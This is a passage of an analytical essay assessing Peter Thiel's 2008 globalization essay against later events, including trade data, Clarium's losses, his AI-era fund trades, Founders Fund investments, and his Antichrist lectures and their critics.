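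Thiel later gave an example that his theory explains better. In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, a public discussion with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he said that investors had been wildly hopeful about Brazil four times in 150 years, each time expecting it to join the world economy and each time ending up disappointed. The founder of the Brazilian oil company OGX was worth $30 billion in 2011 and later owed $1 billion more than he owned. Thiel said that only Brazilian service companies could develop OGX's fields, and that there were none. He also conceded that the oil may never have existed, in which case globalization had little to do with the collapse.

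Almost any boom can count as a bet on globalization, which is a more serious problem for Thiel's explanation. He includes railroads, radio, mansions and outer space. Most fast-growing businesses hope to sell to the whole world, so a historian can usually find a global story behind a boom. Thiel doesn't attempt a fair test, which would compare periods when trade was opening but credit was tight with periods when trade was closing but credit was loose.

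### The forecasts after 2008

Thiel expected globalization to wane in the near future, and world trade did collapse in 2009. It then recovered, but grew more slowly than before. Cowen said in the discussion that trade had grown three times as fast as world output before 2007 and only about as fast as output since the crisis. According to the World Bank, exports and imports together were about 61 percent of world output in 2008 and have mostly stayed between the low fifties and low sixties since.

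That plateau in trade counts against Thiel's bolder forecast that the future would be much more or much less globalist than 2008. He called this a "safe" conclusion because the world was so far from a stable equilibrium. Measured by trade, the world has become neither, and there has been no world war, despite Brexit, a pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and American tariffs.

By 2015 Thiel had moved towards this middle case. He told Cowen that 2007 was probably the peak year of globalization, "like maybe 1913", though there had been no world war, "at least not yet". *Peak globalisation?* (Roggeveen, 2015) highlighted the passage at the time. Thiel advised investors to own things that did not depend on globalization, and preferred California and Texas to New York and Virginia, and Japan to London. This advice is hard to reconcile with the essay, where he tells investors that they have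 no choice but to bet on globalization. He could reply that a slow retreat is not a failure, but that would still mean there are good bets against globalization when it retreats without failing.

His forecast for China was better. He suggested that the China of 2014 might be like the internet of 2007, much larger but with unexpected winners, perhaps companies that were still private. China's output nearly tripled in dollar terms between 2007 and 2014, but in mid-2014 the main Shanghai share index was at about a third of its 2007 peak. Alibaba's parent company, which was private when Thiel wrote, went public in September 2014 in the largest stock market debut up to that time.

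Thiel was less right about who would profit. He told Cowen that only a well-connected member of the Communist Party could take part in the Chinese boom. Yet when Alibaba went public, its two largest shareholders were SoftBank of Japan and Yahoo of the United States, and the largest shareholder in Tencent, the other large Chinese internet company, was South African.

### Clarium's gains and losses

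Thiel was running Clarium while he wrote the essay, so the fund's results can be compared with the essay's argument. O'Reilly's *The Dot-Commer* gives net returns of over 50 percent in both 2003 and 2005, and The Independent's *The Business On... Peter Thiel, Clarium Capital Management* puts the fund's peak assets at $7.2 billion. Thiel told Parloff that the big idea behind the fund was peak oil, the theory that the world was running out of oil and had no easy alternative. Oil reached nearly $140 a barrel in mid-2008 and fell to almost $40 by February 2009.

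Clarium lost 4.5 percent in 2008 and 25.2 percent in 2009 (Waite, 2011, *Looking back at Clarium's descent and Loeb's carbon cash*), and a further 23 percent in 2010, according to The Independent. The loss for 2008 was small because large gains in the first half offset much of the loss in the second, which Gawker's *The Peter Thiel Bubble* puts at 39 percent, citing performance data it had obtained. The losses from mid-2008 onwards compound to about 65 percent, which matches the figure that Spear's quotes from Bloomberg. Most institutional clients left, and by 2014 the fund managed about $200 million, mainly for Thiel, his friends and his family.

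Thiel had foreseen the housing crash, but told Parloff, "We didn't fully believe our own theories about how bad things were." The fund went back into shares too early in 2008, then turned pessimistic and missed the recovery. Simon Kerr, publisher of a hedge fund newsletter, told Financial Advisor that Thiel had the right macroeconomic framework but misjudged how it would play out in markets.

None of this refutes the essay, which gives no dates and recommends no trades in oil or government bonds. The gains before 2008 don't confirm it either, since they depended so much on oil. In early 2009, many investors feared a collapse of the financial system and shares were cheap. An investor who assumed survival, as the optimistic thought experiment requires, had a strong reason to buy. Clarium stayed bearish, and the essay's last pages gave a reason for that too, since they describe bursting bubbles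 and declining trade. Thiel offered a view of the next few years and a view of the century, but no rule for choosing between them when they conflicted.

### The AI boom as a test

AI shares boomed in 2025 and 2026 as new trade barriers went up. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2025 it imposed its highest tariffs in decades. If bubbles are miscalculations about globalization, it is odd that one would form under these conditions. The boom better fits Thiel's 2007 talk, in which he treated booms as bets on the singularity.

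Thiel has been fairly restrained about AI. He told Cowen in 2015 that it felt "slightly overhyped". In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he compared its scale to that of the internet in the late 1990s. By his reasoning, that makes AI both important and a likely source of a bubble.

Thiel's trades show that he changes his mind quickly, but they reveal little about his view of the century. Fortune (2026) reports that his hedge fund, Thiel Macro, sold all its Nvidia shares in the third quarter of 2025, when they made up about 40 percent of the portfolio. *Peter Thiel Sold Every Utility Stock He Owned and Bet $161 Million* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the fund had returned to chips by September 30, 2026, with 35 percent of its $460 million portfolio in a semiconductor fund. The rest was in Amazon, the Argentine oil producer Vista Energy, the power producer Vistra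 and a little Microsoft. If the fund still held the semiconductor stake in mid-November, the stake had lost 23 percent of its value. Such filings list certain holdings on one day each quarter and omit purchase prices, short positions and private companies.

In June the fund had also held $162 million of shares in four utilities. Thiel used utilities in 2008 as his example of shares too dull for a mania, but data centers' demand for electricity has since made some power companies exciting to investors. Vistra's share price more than tripled in 2024.

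A defender of the theory could point out that AI depends on globalization even if it isn't expected to increase it. Nvidia designs its chips in California, a Taiwanese company makes them, and the most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands. Nvidia's shares fell steeply when the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, and jumped when it paused most of them a week later. Most other shares did the same, however, which suggests a general fear of recession more than a special link between AI and world unity.

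Some investors have also profited from the division. American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so investors expected Chinese designers to take over the market there, and shares in one of them, Cambricon, rose several-fold in 2024 and 2025. These investors bet on a less integrated world and could profit without a world war.

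## What carried over into Founders Fund and the Antichrist lectures

Late in the 2008 essay, Thiel tells technology investors to "return to hard and important problems", and he puts security first. He contrasts New Defense, the protective industry he found missing, with the existing arms industry and its "new contraptions that kill large numbers of people". This advice takes up one paragraph in a long essay about globalization, but over the next six years Thiel moved technology to the center of his thinking. He later developed his fear of global tyranny, already present in the essay, into lectures on the Antichrist, by which he means a ruler or system that gains world power by promising safety from catastrophe.

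### A singularity that comes too late

In October 2009, a year after the financial crash, Thiel spoke at the Singularity Summit again. According to a live report in The New Atlantis, he asked the audience to raise their hands for the fears they shared. About 10 percent feared killer robots, 15 percent a totalitarian state that used technology to oppress people, and 30 percent runaway biotechnology. About 30 percent also worried that the singularity would take too long, amid laughter and applause. Thiel said this delay was perhaps the most dangerous case.

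His reason was debt, which borrowers can easily repay only if the economy grows. Americans in the 1960s had expected to become rich and bored, but Thiel said that real wages had not risen since 1973. He called the crash a technology crisis because people had borrowed against progress that never came. In his view, global stability now depended on a "Good Singularity", a phrase that echoes the "good globalization" of the year before.

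The reporter compared this to a poker player who thinks a pair of threes should beat a flush because he has already spent the winnings. The comparison is fair, since needing growth doesn't make it more likely. A reader also objected that Thiel's wage figures left out benefits such as health insurance. Thiel's forecast that there would be no more bubbles for twenty years has also done badly.

Still, the talk changed the argument. By 2009 Thiel feared too little technology at least as much as too much.

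Founders Fund published its manifesto, "What Happened to the Future?", in 2011. Bruce Gibney, then a partner at the fund, wrote it, though people often credit Thiel with its slogan, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters". Gibney argued that venture capital had earned poor returns since the late 1990s because investors had stopped backing transformational technology. He wanted companies that were unpopular, hard to assess and technically risky, but extremely valuable if they worked. This is close to Thiel's distinction between technology and "technology", and to his advice to look for trees that other people undervalue. But Gibney bases his case on ordinary profit and doesn't need the threat of apocalypse to make it.

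*Zero to One* (2014), which Thiel wrote with his former student Blake Masters, goes further than the 2008 essay by distinguishing definite from indefinite optimists. Both expect a better future, but a definite optimist has a plan for building it, while an indefinite optimist doesn't know how it will come about and so spreads his money across many investments. The investor in the 2008 essay is somewhere between the two. He works out what a surviving world would need, which is the start of a plan, but then he buys shares in it and hopes somebody else will build it.

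The book also reverses the essay's ranking of globalization and technology. Thiel writes that "technology matters more", though most people think globalization will define the future. He describes globalization as copying what already works, and says it can't last without new technology because the world would run short of resources. In the last chapter he keeps the essay's stark choice. He argues that people have to create new technology because stagnation leads to conflict, which with modern weapons could lead to extinction. Thiel had returned to something like the view in his 2007 talk, in which the singularity, not trade, separated the best future from the worst.

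### What the fund bought

Several Founders Fund investments seem to answer the essay's call. The closest in name is Anduril, a defense company that Founders Fund partner Trae Stephens helped start in 2017. The fund put $1 billion into it in 2025. Anduril's systems for stopping hostile drones fit New Defense well, but its attack drones and cruise missiles are harder to distinguish from the "contraptions" that Thiel mocked. A better match is Valthos, a much smaller company that the fund backed in 2025. It builds software to detect biological threats and speed up the response to them.

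Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company, too early for the essay to have inspired it. Bullard's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* dates Palantir's incorporation to 2003 and names the CIA as its first major client. When Thiel complained in 2008 that there was no New Defense sector, he already owned part of a company that might have belonged to one, though he doesn't mention it in the essay.

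In AI, Founders Fund was an early backer of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and it later invested in OpenAI. These investments owe more to the world of the Singularity Summits than to the essay, which mentions robots only as murderers. The fund's investment in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, fits the essay even less well. Thiel wrote in a note on the space boom of the 1960s that investors had found "almost nothing of value" in space, "or at least nothing within easy reach". A few months later, the fund invested $20 million in SpaceX.

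Neither Thiel nor the fund appears to have credited the essay with any of these decisions. Even a direct statement crediting it would need some care, because Thiel has explained his 2004 investment in Facebook with two theories. He told Kirkpatrick that the company was perhaps the purest expression of good globalization, and Bullard quotes him as saying, "I bet on mimesis", meaning people's habit of copying one another's desires. He may believe both theories, but he applied at least the first after he had invested.

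### The monster from the sea

The religious theme is easier to document because much of it is in the wording. In the Hoover Institution text, Thiel discusses Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who argued that people escape a war of all against all by giving one power a monopoly on violence. Hobbes called that power Leviathan, after a sea monster in the Bible. Thiel adds that a separate Leviathan in each country would leave the countries at war with one another, so Leviathan must rule them all and "truly be the prince of this world".

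Thiel calls the global order "the prince of this world", the Gospel of John's name for the devil, in the same part of the essay where he tells investors they have no choice but to bet on that order. He also writes that since the seventeenth century a global state or market has been the condition of "this-worldly peace and security". In his later lectures, the Antichrist's slogan is "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

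Another hint is something Thiel leaves out. The third part opens with the cargo list from Revelation, but he cuts it off with an ellipsis after "horses, and chariots". In the Bible the list goes on to slaves and the "souls of men". Thiel supplies the missing item at the end of the same part, where he asks which markets a good globalization could allow. The last one he imagines would trade in "something like the stuff of the minds of men". At that point, he says, the optimistic thought experiment may have "gone terribly wrong".

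The essay ends by contrasting the common faith in efficient markets with "a faith that seemingly still cannot be named". The unnamed faith could be Christianity, which is the obvious reading for anyone who knows the lectures, or it could be a belief in human freedom, since the sentences just before are about how much individual choices matter. The 2008 essay already contains biblical allusions, but Thiel never uses the word "Antichrist" in it, and knowing the later lectures makes the ending seem clearer than it is.

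### Girard, Schmitt and the force that restrains

Better evidence comes from "The Straussian Moment", a paper Thiel presented at a small Stanford seminar in July 2004 and published in 2007. Its title refers to Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who thought that earlier writers hid their most dangerous ideas between the lines. Thiel also uses the phrase "between the lines" in note 6 of the 2008 essay to describe his own hints.

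The seminar brought together followers of René Girard, a French scholar at Stanford whom Thiel had known since his student years. Girard taught that people learn what to want by imitating others, which makes them rivals. He argued that older societies kept the peace by uniting against a scapegoat. The story of the crucifixion exposed the scapegoat as innocent, so scapegoating no longer works well, and nothing reliable has replaced it. Girard therefore read the biblical apocalypse as a prediction that violent people, not God, would destroy the world with ever stronger weapons.

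Thiel's other main source was Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party. Schmitt feared a unified world and identified it with the rule of the Antichrist. He hoped for a katechon, the Greek word in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians for whatever holds back the final evil. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, Farrow (2026) writes that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas. But Palaver told Bullard that Thiel already knew of Schmitt when they met in 1996, at a conference where Palaver was presenting a critique of Schmitt's theory of the Antichrist and the katechon.

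In the 2004 paper, Thiel followed Schmitt in describing a world that had replaced politics with entertainment and economic organization. Its peace would be the "brief harmony that prefigures the final catastrophe". He then rejected Schmitt's solutions as too violent for a nuclear age. He suggested instead that the world's intelligence services secretly coordinate, outside the usual democratic checks, to secure a global American peace.

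Thiel's fear of a falsely peaceful world state predates "The Optimistic Thought Experiment." He had already set out the problem for theologians, and the essay adapts it for investors. It emphasizes the hope of unity and expresses most of the fear through allusions.

### Antichrist or Armageddon

Thiel gave his first major lecture on the Antichrist in Paris in 2023, at an annual conference of Girard scholars. He set out the idea at length in two interviews with Peter Robinson, recorded on October 8, 2024 (Hoover Institution, 2024). In the first interview, Thiel lists nuclear war, engineered diseases, AI weapons and environmental damage as real dangers. He adds a totalitarian world government, which he considers as big a risk as any of these and impossible to reverse.

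In the second interview, published separately by the Hoover Institution (2024), he explains how such a government might arise. He starts from two early twentieth-century novels by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charming Antichrist takes over the world. Neither author gives a convincing reason why people submit. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons provide one. His Antichrist comes to power by "talking about Armageddon all the time", since frightened people will accept a great deal from a ruler who offers to save them.

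Thiel's example of the danger is a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that some future technologies might be controlled only through effective global governance and extremely effective policing. Thiel says that for AI this would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". He also recalls a 1946 film about the atom bomb, *One World or None*. Thiel thinks "one world or none" is the same choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon", but that the religious wording is more hopeful because it makes both options sound terrible, which will lead people to look for a third.

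He nevertheless ranks the two, saying that people should be "way more worried about the Antichrist" because nobody is worried about it. Contrarian investors pick shares this way, but it's a poor way to compare dangers. Neglect is a good reason to give a risk more attention, but it doesn't show that the risk is larger than one many people already fear.

Thiel clearly carries much of the essay over into these interviews. He again uses Zeus's thunderbolts and Jupiter missiles, and the passage between Scylla and Charybdis, the two sea monsters of Greek myth. The monsters stood for outdated wisdom and nihilistic cleverness in 2008, and for Armageddon and world government in 2024.

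Thiel also returns to North Korea but draws a different lesson from it. In the essay, he used its odd foreign trade to show that even a closed country stays in the world economy. In 2024 he uses nearly the same example to ask whether globalization is "just a corrupt racket". He now says that people who see no alternative to globalization develop a kind of Stockholm syndrome and become far too cheerful about it. He still doubts that anyone could reverse globalization completely, but he wants trade treaties negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade.

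That is a criticism of Thiel's own earlier position, though he doesn't present it as one. In 2008 he wrote that world war was the real alternative to good globalization, which is very close to "one world or none". The word "good" was supposed to exclude tyranny, but he gave the reader little help in telling good globalization from tyranny.

Thiel's complaint about public debate has also shifted. He ends the essay by attacking "the unwillingness of the best and brightest" to make sense of the danger. In the lectures, he says that people who warn of catastrophe are preparing the way for a tyrant. The two complaints are compatible, because he thinks the warnings leave out the political risk. He tells Robinson that people who warn about one danger at a time are "not apocalyptic enough". But anyone who follows his advice and talks more about the end of the world also spreads the fear that he says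 the Antichrist will use. Bullard quotes him admitting this possibility.

### From San Francisco to Nashville

Thiel gave four off-the-record lectures in San Francisco in September 2025 for the ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian nonprofit for people in technology. Recordings soon leaked. RealClearReligion's *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Obsession* (2025), drawing on the Washington Post, quotes him as saying the modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, which Thiel once advised.

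*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes how Thiel connects technology and religion. In his view, the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but create a stagnant global state, and AI is the only promising way to avoid stagnation. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and often work on the dangers of AI, therefore look to him like the Antichrist's helpers. The stagnation he warned of in 2009 has become a theological danger. Yet in the first Hoover interview, he said the effective altruists were winning the debate about AI.

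He and Sam Wolfe also wrote two essays for the religious magazine First Things. The first, "Voyages to the End of the World", appeared in the November 2025 issue, according to First Things' *Where Is the Antichrist?*. It traces the Antichrist through works of fiction, including the comic book *Watchmen*, whose villain fakes an alien attack to frighten the superpowers into peace. In the second, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, Thiel and Wolfe regret that Pope Benedict XVI did not teach young people about the apocalypse and the "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before it. Thiel writes there that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist, which Farrow calls untrue.

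Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026, where he spoke behind closed doors and, according to Lichtenberg (2026), tied the Antichrist to the "end of modernity". In March he gave four lectures in Rome. AP's *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep* (2026) reports that the Catholic universities first linked to the event all denied official involvement.

Thiel spoke in Nashville on four Mondays, starting September 28. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, describes guards at the Freemasons' Grand Lodge confiscating notebooks, pens and Bibles. Despite these precautions, the Nashville Scene had transcripts and recordings less than an hour after the first lecture, according to Motycka in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*.

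Politico obtained recordings of the first two evenings, and Tuddenham (2026) relays its report in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*. Thiel accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using AI's unpopularity to gain popularity, and said the pope wanted to distract people from the church's sexual abuse scandals. The pope had published an encyclical on AI in May, and Obama had urged Democrats to prepare a clear AI policy. Motycka, in *Thiel’s 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, complained that after some six hours of lectures Thiel had never delivered the Antichrist he promised.

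Thiel's attack on Obama shows how far he has stretched the idea. He treats a plan for American AI policy as a step towards world government, arguing that a dangerous technology has to be stopped everywhere or it will move to countries that allow it, so national rules will lead to global ones. That is a serious argument, but the history of nuclear weapons counts against it. In the essay, Thiel asked what would happen if there were 20 nuclear states in 2020. There were nine that year, and treaties and inspections helped to keep the number down without a world government.

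### Whom the argument serves

Many critics think the argument serves Thiel's own interests. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that Thiel's Antichrist resembles "everyone who wants to regulate Peter Thiel", from European officials to people who want Palantir to explain its algorithms. He accepts that the theology may be sincere. His main objection is that it ends discussion, because nobody can calmly debate the details of an AI law with a person who thinks the law helps the Antichrist.

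The charge that Thiel's fear conveniently serves his investments is partly right. He was worried about a world state by 2004, long before AI regulation threatened any of those investments, so he didn't invent the fear to protect them. But his examples are increasingly people who would restrict the industries he invests in. Others with large stakes in AI have drawn the opposite conclusion. Tuddenham notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to deliberately slow the growth of AI's abilities, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call.

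Thiel also has defenders. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with him and has known him for almost 25 years, asks readers to "consider the source" in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, pointing to Thiel's early bets on Facebook and Donald Trump. Those bets are a reason to listen to Thiel, but they don't show that he is right about Revelation. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) offers a better defense, finding the lectures "surprisingly libertarian". On that reading, a person can reject the theology and still accept the familiar warning that governments use emergencies to take power and rarely give it back.

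Palaver's criticism goes deeper because he shares much of Thiel's background. He agrees that a world state could become totalitarian, but he objects to looking for a political power to hold it back. Schmitt thought Hitler might be such a power, and so ended up supporting the evil he feared. Thiel acknowledged this danger when he told Cowen in 2024 that a katechon can always turn into the Antichrist, and he avoids naming one. Yet he told Robinson that he prefers "the Christianity of Constantine", the Roman emperor who joined the church to state power, even though he considers Mother Teresa the greater saint. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) rejects that union and traces the katechon to archaic religion instead of Christianity. Like Girard, he thinks sincere Christian practice is enough restraint.

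The hardest question for Thiel is about Palantir, because a world government of the kind he fears would need very good surveillance software. When Douthat asked him in 2025 whether he was building the Antichrist's tools, Thiel said he obviously didn't think so. Bullard put the same question to Palaver, who wasn't sure but suggested that Thiel might be going along with both sides. Palaver said that having "something at stake on all the sides" is a good strategy for someone with the means.
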